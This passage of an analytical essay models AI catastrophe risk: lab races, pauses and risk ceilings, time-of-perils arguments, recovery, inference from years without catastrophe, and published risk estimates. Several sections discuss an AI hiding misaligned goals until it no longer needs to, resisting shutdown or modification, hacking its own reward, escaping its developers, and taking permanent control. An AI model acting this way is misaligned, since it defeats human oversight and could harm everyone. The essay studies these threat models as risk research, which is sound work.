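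Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in the model. If the total hazard at any given common pace stays the same, the risk rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms.

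Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. For example, if its rivals will create a 30 percent risk regardless, the firm weighs the prize only against the risk it would add.

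This gives companies a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone. But they don't always have that reason to support a limit on resources. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give more reason for hope about one firm's restraint than the prize model does, provided that the firm can credibly commit to it. Its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them may benefit.

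In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the outcome of a race depends largely on how quickly competitors can see each other stop. All the danger in the model comes from advancing the most capable technology, so if one of two firms stops, the hazard continues until the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes on past a certain point, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further alone. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race forever, which makes catastrophe certain. Faster monitoring can prevent this, but each firm would still like to stop second, so the technology may advance somewhat too far while they wait for each other.

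### A rival in another country

A government can impose a common rule on its own companies but not on foreign ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and develops at full speed. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan calculates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world for several policies under two assumptions. Under the first, the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by using its own AI for defense. Under the second, each country's AI remains dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff.

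| Leading country's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% capability research, 25% safety research | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but in the first version it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so two highly capable and dangerous systems run at the same time. An early pause again works much better than the ceiling.

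The risks in the right-hand column are so high because the follower never slows down. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might copy American regulation, and points out that slower American companies would give Chinese ones less to copy, but it would prefer an international agreement. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes the plan as a call for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause.

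In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the global risk to 7 percent if the first to finish ends the danger, but only to 79 percent if both must finish. The pause also becomes harder to enforce as it goes on, because inspectors have less time to discover a secret project while the leader can still respond. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project by the follower could overtake the paused leader in 12 months if it started when the pause began, in 8.6 months if it started a year later, and in 5.7 months if it started two years later.

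In Gan's example, inspections with a 32 percent chance of discovering cheating in time are enough to deter it. But maintaining that chance gets more expensive as the available time shrinks, and after month 18.9 it costs the countries more than they gain from cooperating. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and remains worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to month 31.8. The frontier pause in *Plan A* is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

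Gan chose the countries' gains and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The result also depends on the follower having much less computing power than the leader. If the follower had equal computing power but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the same monitoring cost.

### Compliance, measurement and response

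The ceiling model assumes that the company obeys and that the regulator knows the hazard exactly. But a company would know more about its models than its assessors do, and would profit from a low estimate. The AI Futures Project expects cheating on shares of computing power to be easier to catch than cheating on risk estimates, because a company either used the chips for the stated purpose or did not. If a risk estimate is disputed, proving that the assessor was biased may be impossible. A regulator might therefore choose fixed shares of computing power even if a perfectly measured risk ceiling would be safer.

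None of the models fully includes how rivals respond. The 12-month deadline stays the same whatever the laboratory does, though a foreign government that saw its competitor pause might invest more and catch up sooner. In the race between three laboratories, each chooses one share of computing power for the whole takeoff and cannot react if another pulls ahead. The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* continues at full speed even when its own systems become extremely dangerous. If a real follower would slow down at that point, the table overstates the global risk.

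## Danger after the transition, and catastrophes that are not final

In single-launch models, a world that survives the launch is safe for good, and a world that fails loses everything permanently. Both assumptions affect how much reducing the risk is worth and how long it is worth delaying the launch to reduce it.

### What survival is worth if the risk never falls

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and a century counts only if humanity survives it, so the future is worth

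v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1 percent it comes to 999.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. A world that survives has this century and the future beyond it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The policy is therefore worth

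f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk gives a precaution more chance to save the world but also leaves less of a future to save. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2 percent and a twentieth of a century when it is 20 percent.

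A precaution is worth far more in a one-shot model than under a constant risk. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk this century and is then safe for a million years. Cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk were 20 percent every century, the same cut to this century's risk would add a tenth of a century.

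Continuing danger also matters to people who care only about their own lives. If AI still had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year after a successful launch, life expectancy would be 93 years instead of 1,400, and Bostrom's now-or-never threshold would drop from 97 percent to 57 percent.

### A time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high also think it will fall. Thorstad traces this "time of perils" hypothesis to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations either learning to control their new powers or destroying themselves. Suppose the perils last N centuries, including this one, and let V be the value of the future after them. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth about

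f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V.

(Thorstad's full formula also counts the perilous centuries themselves, which add at most f × v.) With a risk of 20 percent per century during the perils, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth this many centuries:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
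| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk now has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should work hard to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

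Thorstad's conclusion that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk also depends on how long the perils last. If they last 20 centuries and the risk afterward is 0.1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth 1.4 centuries when the risk during the perils is 2 percent per century, but only 0.4 when it is 20 percent. If the perils last two centuries, the same cut is worth 2 centuries at the lower risk and 16 at the higher one. People who expect the danger from AI to be resolved within decades, one way or the other, are in effect assuming that the perils last one century, in which case the value of the cut is proportional to the risk.

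Thorstad doubts that the perils will be short. Besides objecting to the Kuznets curve, he finds the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague to assess as it stands. One more specific version is that nations will unite. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so a united world would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as each of them does. Thorstad thinks a 20-fold increase in concern is far too little. This argument is rather loose, since 20 times the concern could reduce the risk by much more or much less than a factor of 20, depending on how well precautions work.

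Ord also doubts that settling space would help in time. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but he puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A misaligned superintelligence that controlled the Earth would be unlikely to spare a few settlers on Mars.

### Whether aligned superintelligence would end the danger

Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. In the discussion under Harris's summary of the paper, a commenter called Larks objected that this is the main reason people believe in a time of perils, so Thorstad had left out the strongest case against his conclusion. Another commenter, titotal, thought he was right to leave it out of a single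 paper, and considered it wishful thinking that AI would bring all risk close to zero forever. By titotal's calculation, if AI permanently halved a risk of 20 percent per century, the value of the future would rise only from four centuries to nine.

Wei Dai asked what could keep the risk as high as 10 percent per century forever. Once a civilization had discovered nearly every technology it could, no new invention would surprise it, and it could build defenses against all known dangers. High risk would persist only if some threat had no practical defense, and Wei Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20 percent.

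This argument is good for pathogens and weapons but weaker for AI, because the system in charge of the defenses could itself become dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that an AI with good goals when it takes over could still go wrong later. People may discover that they specified its goals badly, or the goals may change as the AI redesigns itself. Growiec and Prettner call an AI corrigible if its goals adapt to new information and survive such redesigns.

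They break the total risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it takes over the world's main decisions (p2), that its goals are wrong from the start (p3), and that they are right at first but not corrigible (p4). The probability of doom is

p1 × p2 × [p3 + (1 − p3) × p4].

If each of the four probabilities is one half, the total risk is 19 percent. A one-shot model based only on whether the AI was aligned at takeover would give 12.5 percent, a third less. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers as illustrations, since nobody has surveyed experts on them.

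The possibility that AI will end the perils matters even without confidence that it will. According to the forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Thorstad's result requires near certainty that the risk will never fall to almost nothing, which is hard to justify. Suppose a world that survives this century has a 1 percent chance of being safe for a million years and a 99 percent chance of facing a 20 percent risk in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 2.1 centuries, nearly all of it from the 1 percent chance of safety, compared with 0.1 if the 20 percent risk were certain to continue.

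Some people distrust conclusions that rest on small chances of enormous gains. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving a billion years. If he is right, the chance of surviving that long is not small enough for this objection to apply.

### When the risk falls only part of the way

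Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model that Ord, Thorstad and Thomas Adamczewski developed. The extended version runs in years instead of centuries, lets the risk change in any way over time, and lets a precaution last for any length of time. A law restricting AI computing power might survive for five years before a new government repealed it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years.

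In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.22 percent a year for a century, which adds up to a 20 percent chance, and 0.01 percent a year after that. The universe ends after 10,000 years, and a policy halves the risk for the first five years. The policy is worth about 29 years of life at today's level. If the risk never fell, the policy would be worth 2.5 years, half of the five years it covers, as Thorstad's rule implies. If the risk fell only to 0.1 percent a year, the policy would be worth 5 years. A moderate improvement in later safety therefore adds little, and most of the policy's value in the original example depends on the risk falling by a factor of more than 20.

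A policy that halved the risk for 50 years instead of five would be worth about 290 years. Lasting reductions in risk are worth more than temporary ones even if the perils never end. In Thorstad's model with a 20 percent risk per century, a 10 percent cut in every century's risk is worth 0.56 centuries, over five times as much as the same cut in this century alone. A 90 percent cut in every century is worth 45 centuries. Safety knowledge that protects all later AI systems would have this lasting effect.

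### Delay when the danger outlasts the takeoff

Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because an AI that dominates human experts and is still under control could help to align its successors. An appendix drops this assumption. The final model continues to pose a risk, which halves every eight months as safety research goes on. Gan keeps the total risk at full speed at 75 percent, so in these versions the danger comes later but is no greater overall. The table shows the total risk under policies that each delay development by up to a year:

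| Policy | Danger ends with the takeoff | A quarter of the hazard comes afterwards | Five sixths comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 63% | 45% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 55% | 23% |
| Pause with safety research | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Fixed shares of computing power | 16% | 15% | 11% |

A pause with safety research lowers the risk by about the same amount in all three cases. The ceiling lowers the risk far more when the danger continues after the takeoff, because it slows development near the end of the takeoff. Most of what the laboratory learns at that stage would come too late if the danger ended with the takeoff, but it protects people for years if the danger continues.

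In Gan's formula for the value of a month's pause, m × A − w, the hazard still ahead, A, now includes everything after the takeoff. A month's pause at month 17 adds 0.126 to the cumulative hazard in the main scenario, but removes 0.079 if five sixths of the hazard comes after the takeoff. By this formula, pausing remains worthwhile until the takeoff ends. Pausing at that point makes no difference, because the laboratory would run the final model while studying it anyway.

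Continuing danger therefore strengthens the case for a late slowdown, but only if safety research keeps making progress. If that progress stopped when the takeoff ended, the hazard would stay constant, and a delay could only postpone catastrophe.

### How much delayed doom is acceptable

Growiec and Prettner ask what risks a planner should accept in return for letting AI take over. They argue that growth can accelerate dramatically only if people stop making the important decisions, because human judgment is too slow. In one of their cases, consumption grows by 30 percent a year after a takeover instead of 1.75 percent without one, and the discount rate is 3 percent. The planner accepts at most these dangers:

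| Danger after takeover | Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | More curved utility (γ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 45% chance | 0.28% chance |
| Extinction after 50 years | certainty | 1.2% chance |
| Certain extinction at a known date | after 42 years | after 196 years |
| Hazard that rises to a permanent level | 1.7% a year | 0.009% a year |

(The paper's text gives the limit for immediate extinction at γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.)

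Delaying doom by 50 years makes the acceptable risk of it about four times as high at γ = 1.5, because people enjoy 50 good years first and the planner discounts the years after that. A one-shot model that treated all doom as immediate would overstate this planner's loss. A planner who did not discount the future would gain much less from the delay.

The limits in the right-hand column seem too strict to me. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones puts it at about 6. With Jones's value, the planner would accept a 16 percent chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 63 years. Growiec and Prettner's claim that even very small risks justify giving up the benefits of a takeover therefore depends heavily on how they measure consumption.

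They also model a danger that builds up slowly, as an AI ignores the side effects of growth on the environment or on people's minds. The hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by the same amount every year. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.03 percentage points a year, humanity lasts 72 years on average. If consumption grew a quarter as fast, the average would double to 145 years, but extinction would still be certain.

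### Whether a takeover is permanent

Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI improves much faster than people do. An AI with almost any goal would also have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing it. They conclude that developers must solve alignment on the first critical try.

In their model, takeover is an absorbing state but not always a catastrophe. If the AI is aligned and corrigible, takeover leads to what they call "cornucopia". In Gan's model, a permanent takeover is itself the catastrophe, so the probability of takeover means different things in the two models.

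Even an AI that maximizes human welfare could leave many people badly off. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI maximizing total welfare might create a huge population whose lives were barely worth living. One maximizing average welfare might keep the population small through birth control or even killing. These outcomes could be as permanent as extinction, though not as bad.

Only one of Growiec and Prettner's five kinds of failure leaves room for recovery. An AI that runs the whole economy might stop working, for instance because it has found a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing anything. People would then have to rebuild what they could, possibly amid violent conflict and with primitive technology. Growiec and Prettner say that whether this would threaten humanity's survival depends on the state of the world at the time.

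Their argument for permanence is most convincing for an AI that has gained control of the economy and the armed forces. A weaker system might escape its developers and still be defeated. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who commented on Harris's summary, expects the danger of escapes to recur as long as AI is more capable than people. But he thinks society can put several barriers in an AI's way and prepare weapons and detection systems to use against any that escape. If these worked, an escape could be a serious disaster without being final.

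### What a chance of recovery changes

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p, and humanity recovers from it with probability q. Let a be the share of the future's value that remains after a recovery, and b the share that remains without one. The expected loss, as a share of the future's value, is

p × [1 − q × a − (1 − q) × b].

If failure is total and permanent, q and b are zero and the expected loss is p. With p at 20 percent, that is a loss of 20 percent of the future's value. The expected loss falls to 14.5 percent if there is a 25 percent chance of a recovery that preserves 80 percent of the value, and life under permanent AI rule retains 10 percent of it.

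How much recovery matters depends on whether we count the loss to future generations as well as to people now alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The two are almost equally bad for people now alive, but the first might set humanity back only by the centuries that survivors need to rebuild. Parfit thought the second was many times worse.

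This difference also affects the launch date. In the earlier waiting-rule example, humanity does best to launch after 39 years, when the risk has fallen from 50 percent to about 1 percent. If humanity had a 75 percent chance of recovering fully from a failed launch, only a quarter of the launch risk would be permanent. It could then launch after 25 years, at a 4 percent risk of failure. If a failed launch killed almost everyone, possible recovery would hardly change the best date for people now alive.

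When the danger recurs, a chance of recovery lowers the rate at which the world enters the absorbing state. With a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a year and a 50 percent chance of recovery each time, the hazard of permanent loss is 0.5 percent a year. That raises the chance of avoiding permanent loss for a century from 37 to 61 percent, but permanent loss is still certain eventually. If every catastrophe were recoverable, there would be no absorbing state, and the useful measure would be the share of time humanity spends in good condition. If good periods last 100 years on average before a collapse, that share is 91 percent when recovery takes 10 years and 50 percent when it takes 100.

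Recovery also gives people a chance to learn. Suppose a society deploys ten AI systems in turn, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe:

| What happens after a catastrophe | Chance of permanent loss over ten deployments |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 65% |
| 50% chance of recovery, later risk unchanged | 40% |
| 50% chance of recovery, later risk falls to 2% per system | 34% |
| 50% chance of recovery, later risk rises to 20% per system | 46% |

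Learning reduces the risk only modestly in this example, because nobody can learn from the first catastrophe until it has happened, and half the time it is final. The last row covers the possibility that a disaster leaves governments weaker or more hostile to each other. Minor failures would be much better to learn from, provided they resembled the dangerous ones and developers noticed them and changed course.

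The chance of recovery probably also falls as AI spreads through the economy. Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated world to run on factories and computers that people could not operate or maintain by themselves. A breakdown that might cause a few bad years early in this process could be permanent if it happened decades later. Governments could therefore reduce the expected loss without making AI safer, for example by keeping enough people trained to run farms, power grids and water supplies without AI.

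## Estimating a hazard that has never been observed

Every hazard rate in these models is an assumption or somebody's judgment, because an AI catastrophe has never happened. The only direct evidence is that humanity has survived so far, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dangerous AI would have been to cause a catastrophe by now.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is safe for good and a 50 percent chance that it carries a constant hazard of 10 percent a year. The expected hazard is then 5 percent a year. Under a safe AI, humanity is certain to be alive after t years. Under a dangerous one, the probability is e^(−0.1t). By Bayes' rule, the probability that AI is dangerous, given t years without a catastrophe, is

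e^(−0.1t) / (1 + e^(−0.1t)).

After ten years this is 0.37/1.37, or 27 percent, so the expected hazard has fallen from 5 percent to about 2.7 percent.

| Quiet years so far | Probability that AI is dangerous | Expected hazard per year | Chance of catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 32% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.2% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.4% |

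Neither of the two possible hazards has changed. If AI is dangerous, the risk of catastrophe over the next ten years is still 63 percent, however many years have passed without one.

In this example the danger is one-shot, since AI is either safe or dangerous from the day people switch it on. The chance that catastrophe ever happens is 50 percent, the same as for a launch with a 50 percent risk. But the risk is spread over decades, and to an observer it looks like a hazard that safety work is steadily lowering. If the dangerous kind of AI had a hazard of 10 percent a month, the uncertainty would be mostly resolved within three years.

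Survival alone can't show which explanation is right. In a second world, the hazard is known to start at 5 percent a year, and safety research lowers it along the path in the table. That world has the same chance of surviving to any given date as the first. But stopping research after ten years would leave its hazard at 2.7 percent, while stopping it in the first world would change nothing, because the research there had no effect. A government that credits its safety program for a decade without catastrophe could be mistaking the first world for the second.

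### Weak systems and hidden failures

A quiet year is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous AI would probably have caused a catastrophe during it. Quiet years multiply the odds that AI is dangerous by e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard a dangerous AI would have produced over those years. If past systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their goals, H is zero and the odds don't change. If their hazard was a hundredth of that in the example, ten quiet years would lower the probability of danger by only a quarter of a percentage point.

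The same problem would arise within a single takeoff. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 a month at the end. Someone who initially considered this scenario and a harmless takeoff equally likely would still give the dangerous one a 46 percent probability after a first year without catastrophe. At that point, nearly nine tenths of the dangerous scenario's total hazard would still be ahead.

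A dangerous system might also behave well on purpose. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warns of failures that become obvious only when it is too late. An AI that knew its goals differed from its developers' might hide this until it no longer needed to. We would then expect quiet years even if AI were dangerous, so observing them would not be reassuring.

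Smaller incidents can be more informative than survival. Suppose a dangerous AI would cause an average of one serious but recoverable incident a year, on top of its 10 percent hazard of catastrophe, and a safe AI would cause neither. A year without either would lower the probability that the AI is dangerous from 50 to 25 percent. But this too works only if a dangerous system would cause smaller incidents before a catastrophe.

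### Observer selection and natural extinction

If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to examine the record. Anyone who looks back on human history will therefore find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. This observer-selection effect might seem to make the record worthless for estimating the risk.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) examines this problem for natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate were as high as 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be 10 percent. The genus *Homo* has survived for two million years, which would have a 10 percent chance at a yearly rate of 1 in 870,000, so the true rate is probably below that.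 By the stricter one-in-a-million standard, this longer record rules out only rates above 1 in 140,000.

One test for selection effects assumes that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. If this step happens by chance, the bounds barely change. Even if it usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. When extinction is very likely, the few lineages that produce observers must do so unusually early, so those observers see a short history.

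The bias can be severe if observers need a fixed amount of time to appear. If that time were 190,000 years, every observer would see a survival record at least that long, so only the last 10,000 years of a 200,000-year record would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a rigid requirement implausible because biological and cultural change involves a good deal of luck.

For AI, selection matters less. People were keeping records long before anyone built an AI system, so by the same reasoning every year since the first one counts fully as evidence, but there have been few such years. By the 10 percent standard, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only hazards above 23 percent a year. Lowering the bound to 1 percent a year would take 230 years without a catastrophe, and the hazard would have to stay constant throughout, which is unlikely while AI is improving.

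Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their method gives no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. They were also able to check their result against the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species, but nobody has comparable records of other civilizations that built advanced AI.

### Published estimates

Modellers therefore rely on people's judgments, which concern different events over different periods. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability, with no end date, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 respondents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years, from a 2023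 survey of researchers. The 1.8-point difference between the means does not measure the risk after the first century, because the questions were also worded differently.

People still usually cite these researcher figures, though they are three years old. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not yet published the results when it wrote the page. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. We can't infer their risk estimates from that preference, because someone could hold it whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent.

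The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which has the newest forecasts covering several dates. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert gives a 10 percent chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and a 2 percent chance if progress is slow.

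Forecasters' estimates have remained far apart even after long discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all of them experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

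Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years. *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that Ord also thought transformative AI might well arrive after that period. His estimate therefore includes worlds where transformative AI does not arrive within the 100 years, so the risk if it does arrive by then must be higher than one in ten.

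Several recent warnings concern much shorter periods. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gives no number. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China carry out *Plan A*, his group's proposal for slowing AI.

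| Who | Event | Period | Date of estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's group | Irreversible AI takeover | 18-month full-speed takeoff | August 2026 | 75% |
| Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe despite *Plan A* | None stated | July 2026 | About 15% |
| Anthropic safety researcher | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 | Over 10% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2100 | Mid-2026 | 10% |
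| Experts, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2100 | Mid-2026 | 2% |
| Concerned experts | AI-caused existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 2024 | 20% |
| Skeptical forecasters | AI-caused existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 2024 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI | To 2100 | 2022 | 25% |
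| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 2020 | 10% |

The rows can't simply be ranked, because they define catastrophe differently. An AI that took permanent control without killing many people would count for Kokotajlo's group but not for the experts surveyed in mid-2026. If terrorists used AI to design a pandemic that killed 15 percent of humanity, and the rest recovered, that might count for those experts but not for Ord. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example that assumes a full-speed takeoff is already under way.

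Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organizers asked the audience a similar question, and the average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with the researchers' 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to different wording and more than two years of AI progress.

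Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to settle these disagreements. If the concerned group's 20 percent risk were spread evenly up to 2100, the group would expect a cumulative hazard of only about 0.03 over those ten years. After that, someone who began with equal trust in both groups would still give the concerned group a 49 percent chance of being right. The participants therefore looked for other questions, with answers due by 2030, that would change their minds more.

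### From a total to a yearly rate

A hazard model needs a rate for each year, and deriving one from any of these totals requires an assumption about timing. Ord's 10 percent, spread evenly over a century, gives a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, close to the present-day rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If all the danger falls within 20 years of some future breakthrough, the hazard is zero until then and 0.5 percent a year during those 20 years. If the danger comes from a single launch, the total is a 10 percent risk on one day rather than a yearly rate.

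Timing makes an even larger difference to the annual rate implied by the researchers' median of 5 percent. Spread evenly over 100 years, that risk is about 0.05 percent a year. If it all falls within an 18-month takeoff, the rate is 3.4 percent a year, or 67 times as much. A regulator who used the first rate to set a monthly limit would find the limit far too strict in the second case, although the total risk is the same.

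The 2026 expert survey is more useful than most because it asks about three dates. If progress is rapid, the median probabilities are 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If it is slow, they are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. Converting each total to cumulative hazard, subtracting the previous one and dividing by the years between gives these average rates:

| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
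|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.21% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | 0.11% a year |
| Whole period, if constant | 0.03% a year | 0.14% a year |

Even here, the rate within each period is an assumption. The 1 percent risk before 2030 could all fall in the last few months. The medians for different dates may also come from different people, so the columns do not describe any one expert's view.

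The fall after 2050 has two possible explanations, as in the mixture example. The experts may expect people to make AI safer by then. Or they may be unsure whether AI is dangerous at all, but expect that if it is, the catastrophe will probably come early. Only the first explanation attributes the fall to safety work in the coming decades.

Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. The same experts give a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they see a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035, which makes the overall chances roughly 16 percent and 31 percent. The next decade will provide some evidence about how well experts judge AI accidents, though someone who judges accidents well could still be wrong about extinction.

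### State risk or step risk

Whether slowing down adds danger depends partly on how much of the hazard comes from running existing systems (state risk) and how much from building new ones (step risk). Gan assumes an even split, without measuring it. In principle, the timing of dangerous incidents could help estimate the split. Incidents from state risk should keep occurring for as long as a model stays in use, while those from step risk should cluster around the training and first use of new models and stop when development pauses. But no pause in frontier development has yet lasted long enough to allow the comparison.

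Some events of 2026 point to state risk. The AI Futures Project cites a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as an example of a safety incident whose details companies could publish or share with third parties. Rodriguez and Kokotajlo discuss it as a failure that OpenAI would learn from. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such an order makes sense only if some of the danger continues while a model is available. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause a major AI disaster, the most common answers were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, both of which also come from systems in use.

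Other evidence suggests that the risk comes in steps. Some of the same forecasters took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold. Kokotajlo expects several major changes of method before superintelligence, with many training runs in between, and thinks developers may repeatedly have to stop and start again with a different design.

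An incident may involve both kinds of risk, because training can create a flaw that does harm only months later. Suppose each new model has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a catastrophe hazard of 10 percent a month until a new model replaces it. Compare two ways of getting through 12 models:

| Time each model stays in use | Risk per model | Risk over one year | Risk over 12 models |
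|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 12 months | 3.5% | 3.5% | 35% |

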